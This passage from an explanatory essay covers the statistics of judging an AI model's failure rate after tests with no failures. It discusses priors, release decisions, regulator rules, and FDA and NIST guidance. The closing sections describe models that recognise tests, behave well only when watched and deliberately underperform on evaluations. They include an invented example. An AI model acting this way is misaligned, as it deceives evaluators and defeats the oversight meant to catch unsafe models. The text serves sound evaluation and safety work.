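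Treating the posterior mean as the true rate also changes the forecast. With the uniform prior the mean is 0.0998%, and at that rate all 1,000 uses would succeed only 37% of the time. The forecast of 50% is higher because the posterior includes many rates close to zero, at which 1,000 successes are almost certain. It also includes rates well above the mean, so a run with many failures is also more likely than at the mean rate.

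The predicted probability of no failures falls quickly as the planned number of uses grows. For 10,000 uses, it is 9% with the uniform prior and 30% with the Jeffreys prior. To be 95% sure that 1,000 uses will all succeed, an assessor would need 18,999 trials without a failure with the uniform prior, or about 9,300 with the Jeffreys prior.

### Three is not a limit on future failures

The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate, which limits the average number of failures in further runs of n uses to three. A single run can have more, as Tuyl and colleagues showed in 2009. If the model's rate were exactly at the bound, 1,000 uses would produce four or more failures about 35% of the time.

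After 1,000 trials without a failure, a uniform prior gives probabilities of about 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25% for zero, one, two and three failures in the next 1,000. The probability of at most three is therefore about 94%, just short of 95%. A frequentist calculation gives nearly the same result without a prior. If 2,000 trials contain four failures, the chance that all four fall in the second thousand is about one in 16, or 6.25%. Tuyl and colleagues report a confidence of between 87.5% and 93.75% for the limit of three and suggest a "Rule of Four" instead. With a Jeffreys prior, an upper limit of two failures is enough for 95%.

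### When only the posterior mean matters

Whether a 50% chance of at least one failure is acceptable depends on what failures cost. Suppose each use is worth £1 and each failure costs £800. The average gain per use is then 1 − 800p pounds, where p is the failure rate. This is linear in p, so its average over the posterior equals its value at the posterior mean. For the 1,000 planned uses, the expected gain is £202 with the uniform prior and £600 with the Jeffreys prior. Someone who used the upper confidence bound as the failure rate would expect to lose about £1,390 and would not release the model.

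If each use is worth £1, release is worthwhile as long as a failure costs less than £1,002 with the uniform prior or £2,002 with the Jeffreys prior. Using the confidence bound as the failure rate would lower the limit to £334. The width of the interval does not affect this decision. Two posteriors with the same mean support the same choice, even if one has a much longer upper tail.

The cost of a failure may be harder to estimate than its probability. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish reliability from safety, because a system can fail rarely but catastrophically, or often but harmlessly. A test with no failures doesn't show how serious failures will be, so the £800 has to come from another source.

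### When the upper tail matters

Now suppose the customer will cancel the contract after four failures. With the uniform prior, the chance of four or more failures in 1,000 uses is 6.2%. If the company knew the rate was exactly 0.0998%, the chance would be 1.9%, although the expected number of failures would be the same. When harm grows faster than the number of failures, uncertainty about the rate raises the expected harm from release, so the posterior mean is no longer enough to decide whether to release.

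The tail also matters if a contract or a regulator sets a limit on the failure rate itself. With a limit of 0.2%, the posterior probability that the model exceeds it is 13.5% with the uniform prior and 4.5% with the Jeffreys prior. Both are default priors, but a company that has to be 95% sure of meeting the limit could release the model only with the Jeffreys prior.

Kaur derives the standard of evidence by comparing the harm of releasing an unsafe model with the harm of needlessly delaying a safe one. If the first is L times as bad, release is justified once the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L. With L = 100 and even prior odds, meeting this standard takes 915 trials without a failure if the unsafe and safe failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, and 9,204 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. The company's 1,000 trials are therefore enough in the first case, but in the second they leave odds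 of about 0.6 to 1 that the model has the higher rate.

This calculation assumes a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe models. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, a model that fails on 0.1% of tasks causes only twice as much harm as one that fails on 0.05%. A loss ratio of 100 is then hard to justify, unless a law or contract makes the difference between those rates matter that much.

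### What another 1,000 trials are worth

The company could run 1,000 more trials before deciding. Winkler and colleagues point out that this choice requires the full posterior, because it depends on the probability of each possible result of the new trials. With a Beta posterior, the number of failures in the new trials has a beta-binomial distribution, which is a binomial distribution averaged over the possible failure rates. The table uses the uniform prior, the £800 cost and the same 1,000 planned uses.

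| Failures in 1,000 more trials | Probability | New posterior mean | Expected gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.05% | £600 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.10% | £201 |
| 2 or more | 25% | 0.15% or more | negative, so no release |

Testing first has an expected gain of £351, compared with £202 for releasing now. The difference of £149 is the most the company should pay for the new trials, or about 15p each. Even a test that revealed the exact failure rate would be worth only £228. But if the company planned a million uses with the same costs and benefits, it could pay up to £149 for each of the 1,000 trials.

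The new trials are valuable because their results might change the decision. An assessor who treated 0.1% as the known rate would release the model whatever the results, so would see no reason to run the trials. With the Jeffreys prior, which puts less probability on high failure rates, the same trials would be worth only £36 in total.

Delay also has a drawback that the table does not include, since customers go without the model while testing continues. If failures are easy to notice and release is easy to reverse, the company might do better to release the model to a few users and count their tasks as further trials. That would be a poor plan if a single failure could do irreversible damage.

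### A newborn's positive test

Using the upper bound as the rate can make a decision less cautious, even though it can only make the model look worse. Winkler and colleagues describe a case in which this happened. One author's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive in an experimental screening programme for certain genetic metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 children had correctly tested negative. A failure here is a false positive, so these were 13,000 trials without a failure.

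Her parents needed to know the probability that she had the disorder. By Bayes' rule, this is

P(D) s / [P(D) s + (1 − P(D)) f],

where P(D) is the share of newborns with the disorder, s is the chance that an affected child tests positive and f is the false-positive rate. The authors took P(D) to be one in 250,000 and s to be 99.9%. Among 250,000 newborns, there would then be about one true positive.

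The rule of three gives an upper bound on f of 3/13,000, which would mean about 58 false positives for that one true positive. Winkler and colleagues give the probability of disease after a positive test as 1.8%, though their rounded inputs give 1.7%. They preferred a Beta(1, 999) prior, based on what they knew about the test and on advice from medical experts. With that prior, the posterior mean of f after the 13,000 negatives is 1/14,000, or about 18 false positives per 250,000 newborns, which makes the probability of disease 5.3%.

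The posterior mean is the right input because it is the probability that the next healthy child tests positive. The upper bound exaggerates the number of false alarms, which makes a positive result look less serious and could lead a doctor to dismiss a sick child. Using the observed rate of zero would overstate the risk, since it implies that every child who tests positive has the disease. The probability of disease after a positive result also depends on the prior. It is about 5% with a uniform prior and about 9% with a Jeffreys prior.

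The same problem could arise with a program that monitors an AI system for sabotage and has never raised a false alarm. If operators used the upper bound on its false-alarm rate in Bayes' rule, they would take its first alarm less seriously than they should. Winkler and colleagues advise assessors to be "candid" about the probabilities. The calculation can then include the harm from a mistake as a loss.

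### A rule that needs no prior

These calculations suit a company that makes its own decision and bears the losses. A regulator's position is different because developers gain from a release and may also propose the prior. For example, a developer who persuaded the regulator to accept the contrast-agent prior could claim, without running any trials, to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1%.

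The developer and the regulator don't have to agree on a prior to use a rule such as "release only after 299 trials without a failure". As with the red-team prompts, a model with a failure rate above 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing, whatever either of them believes.

There is a similar guarantee for the failures that customers experience. Suppose the company releases a model only after 1,000 trials without a failure, and the customer then uses it 1,000 times. If a model that doesn't pass causes no failures in use, the average number for a model with rate p is

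1,000p(1 − p)^1000.

If a model is released only after 1,000 trials without a failure, the expected number of failures in its first 1,000 uses is at most 0.37, counting zero if it fails the test. This maximum occurs at a failure rate of about 0.1%. The expected number is smaller at lower rates because the model seldom fails in use, and at higher rates because it seldom passes the test. Calculating this limit requires no prior, but the limit applies to the average over all models that take the test, not only those that pass.

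Under the 299-trial rule, which allows no failures, a model that fails on 0.1% of tasks passes only 74% of the time. A longer test that allows some failures would be fairer to good models. With 1,000 trials and up to four failures allowed, a model with a failure rate of 1% passes 2.9% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% passes 99.6% of the time. The regulator has to set the number of trials and allowed failures in advance, and prevent developers from retaking the test until they pass.

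Bounded error doesn't limit the share of bad models among those that pass, as the example of the 10,000 models showed. The rule also doesn't account for consequences, so a regulator that used the same 299 trials for a spelling checker and a medical adviser would be treating their failures as equally serious. But developers have less room to influence this rule than to influence a prior, which seems a good reason to prefer it when the regulator can't check the evidence behind the developers' beliefs. Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise, but the regulator would still have to judge whether the developer's θ was justified.

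### How regulators combine the two

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem when drug companies submit trials of their own products. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a non-binding draft published in January, explains how companies can use a posterior to support a claim that a drug works. A trial typically succeeds if

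Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and c is the posterior probability required.

One way to choose a and c is to limit how often the trial would succeed if the drug had no effect, typically to 2.5% of the time or less. This makes a Bayesian analysis meet a frequentist standard. If the prior accurately summarises existing evidence, the company and the FDA can instead interpret the posterior directly as the probability that the drug works. If that probability is 98%, they decide whether a 2% chance that it doesn't work is small enough. The draft also allows success criteria that minimise expected loss, including the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one.

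Calibration can change a release decision. Suppose a regulator requires a 95% posterior probability, under a Jeffreys prior, that the failure rate is below 0.2%. The company's 1,000 trials without a failure meet this standard. But a model with a failure rate of exactly 0.2% would have a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 1,497 trials, and if none of them fail, the posterior probability is about 98.6%. To reach the same decision as the confidence bound, the regulator would have to raise the required posterior probability from 95% to about 98.6%.

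Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, write that the FDA no longer insists on this kind of error control when the prior is informative, which they call a major break from the past. They say the FDA still insists on it when the prior is noninformative, and they consider that reasonable because such an analysis works much like a frequentist one. But the draft itself says only that calibration "may be useful" in designs with noninformative priors.

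Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that companies could still use the prior to insert optimistic assumptions that serve their interests. They ask analysts always to state the prior clearly and show readers how much it influenced the result. In its draft, the FDA asks companies to specify and justify the prior before the trial. It also recommends simulating the trial under other plausible priors, including pessimistic ones, to see how often the analysis would reach a wrong conclusion. Where similar drugs have repeatedly failed, a company could use a sceptical prior that makes large benefits unlikely.

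These requirements are easier to meet with relevant earlier data. One of the draft's examples is Rebyota, which the FDA approved in 2022 to prevent a gut infection from recurring. The main analysis of its final trial formally included results from an earlier trial of the same product. A retrained language model may differ more from its predecessor than a drug does between trials.

Gelman and colleagues also question whether regulators avoid priors by following frequentist rules. They cite a survey of 912 FDA applications in which decisions did not consistently refer to earlier reasoning and some approvals came from reinterpreting existing evidence. The regulator's judgement already affects these decisions, and a stated prior would at least make that judgement visible.

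Official guidance on AI evaluation is newer, and much of it is about how to run tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that covers choosing benchmarks, running tests and analysing results. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and qualifying any claims. NIST has also applied mixed models, which estimate effects for language models and questions together, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES framework uses credible intervals.

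Britain and the United States also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. It also excludes red-teaming and tests of how likely models are to behave in certain ways, which safety claims about failure rates most often need. A company that used the guide to run its 1,000 trials well would still have to decide for itself whether the results justify release.

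### Errors outside both intervals

The confidence and credible intervals both assume that test tasks resemble those in actual use. Kaur shows that, without some assumption linking test tasks to actual use, a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Suppose one kind of request makes up 0.1% of the test distribution and 10% of actual use, and the model always fails on it. A test of 1,000 tasks would contain no such request 37% of the time. The company could then report an upper bound of 0.30% on the failure rate for a model that fails on at least 10% of its users' tasks.

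A weak assumption is enough to bound the failure rate in use. If no kind of task is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, that rate is at most ten times the rate in the test, and the confidence bound becomes 3.0%. The company would need usage records to justify the factor of ten, and it may have none before release.

NAAIMES recommends making prompts, interactions and task difficulty as close to real use as practical. Safety benchmarks often fall short of this in their settings as well as their prompts. Broadwater notes that they typically run each prompt once, often at temperature zero, while users may get more variable outputs. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST warned against assuming that results from its new programme of blind tests on hidden data predict performance in all real applications, because the first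 version has few datasets and tasks.

Scoring errors can be just as important. If an automated scorer misses half of all failures, regardless of type, the bound on the true failure rate doubles to 0.60%. NAAIMES tells testers to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. When the failure rate is very low, that sample has to be large. If people review 100 of the 1,000 passes and find no missed failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of passes that were really failures is 2.95%, about ten times the bound the company wanted to report. Giving the scorer known failures and counting how many it catches would be more efficient, although a new model's failures may be harder to spot than the known ones.

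Models that recognise a test and behave differently are a harder problem, because more trials may not help. Kaur writes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, but gives no figure for how often this happens. If a model detects the test and adopts one policy for all of it, the trials mostly provide information about that policy.

In an invented example, an assessor gives a 5% probability that a model is test-aware, meaning that it never fails when it recognises a test but fails on 2% of real tasks. Otherwise the model is ordinary and fails on 0.1% of both test tasks and real tasks. If a test-aware model recognises every test task, it always completes 1,000 trials without a failure, while an ordinary model does so 37% of the time. After such a run, the probability that the model is test-aware rises from 5% to 12.5%. The expected failure rate on real tasks rises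 from 0.20% to 0.34%, which is above the confidence bound.

If the model recognises only 90% of the test tasks, it fails on 0.2% of all test tasks and has a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. The same run then lowers the probability that the model is test-aware to 1.9%. The assessor therefore needs an estimate of how often the model can tell a test from real use, and can't get one from the number of failures.

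Kaur recommends checking a test on a positive control, a reference model already known to produce the harmful behaviour. The more often the test detects that behaviour in the control, the stronger the evidence when the new model shows no failures. But if the new model recognises the test and the control does not, this check will overstate the test's power to detect failures in the new model. Using tasks from real work, with the same tools and settings, would make the test harder to recognise.
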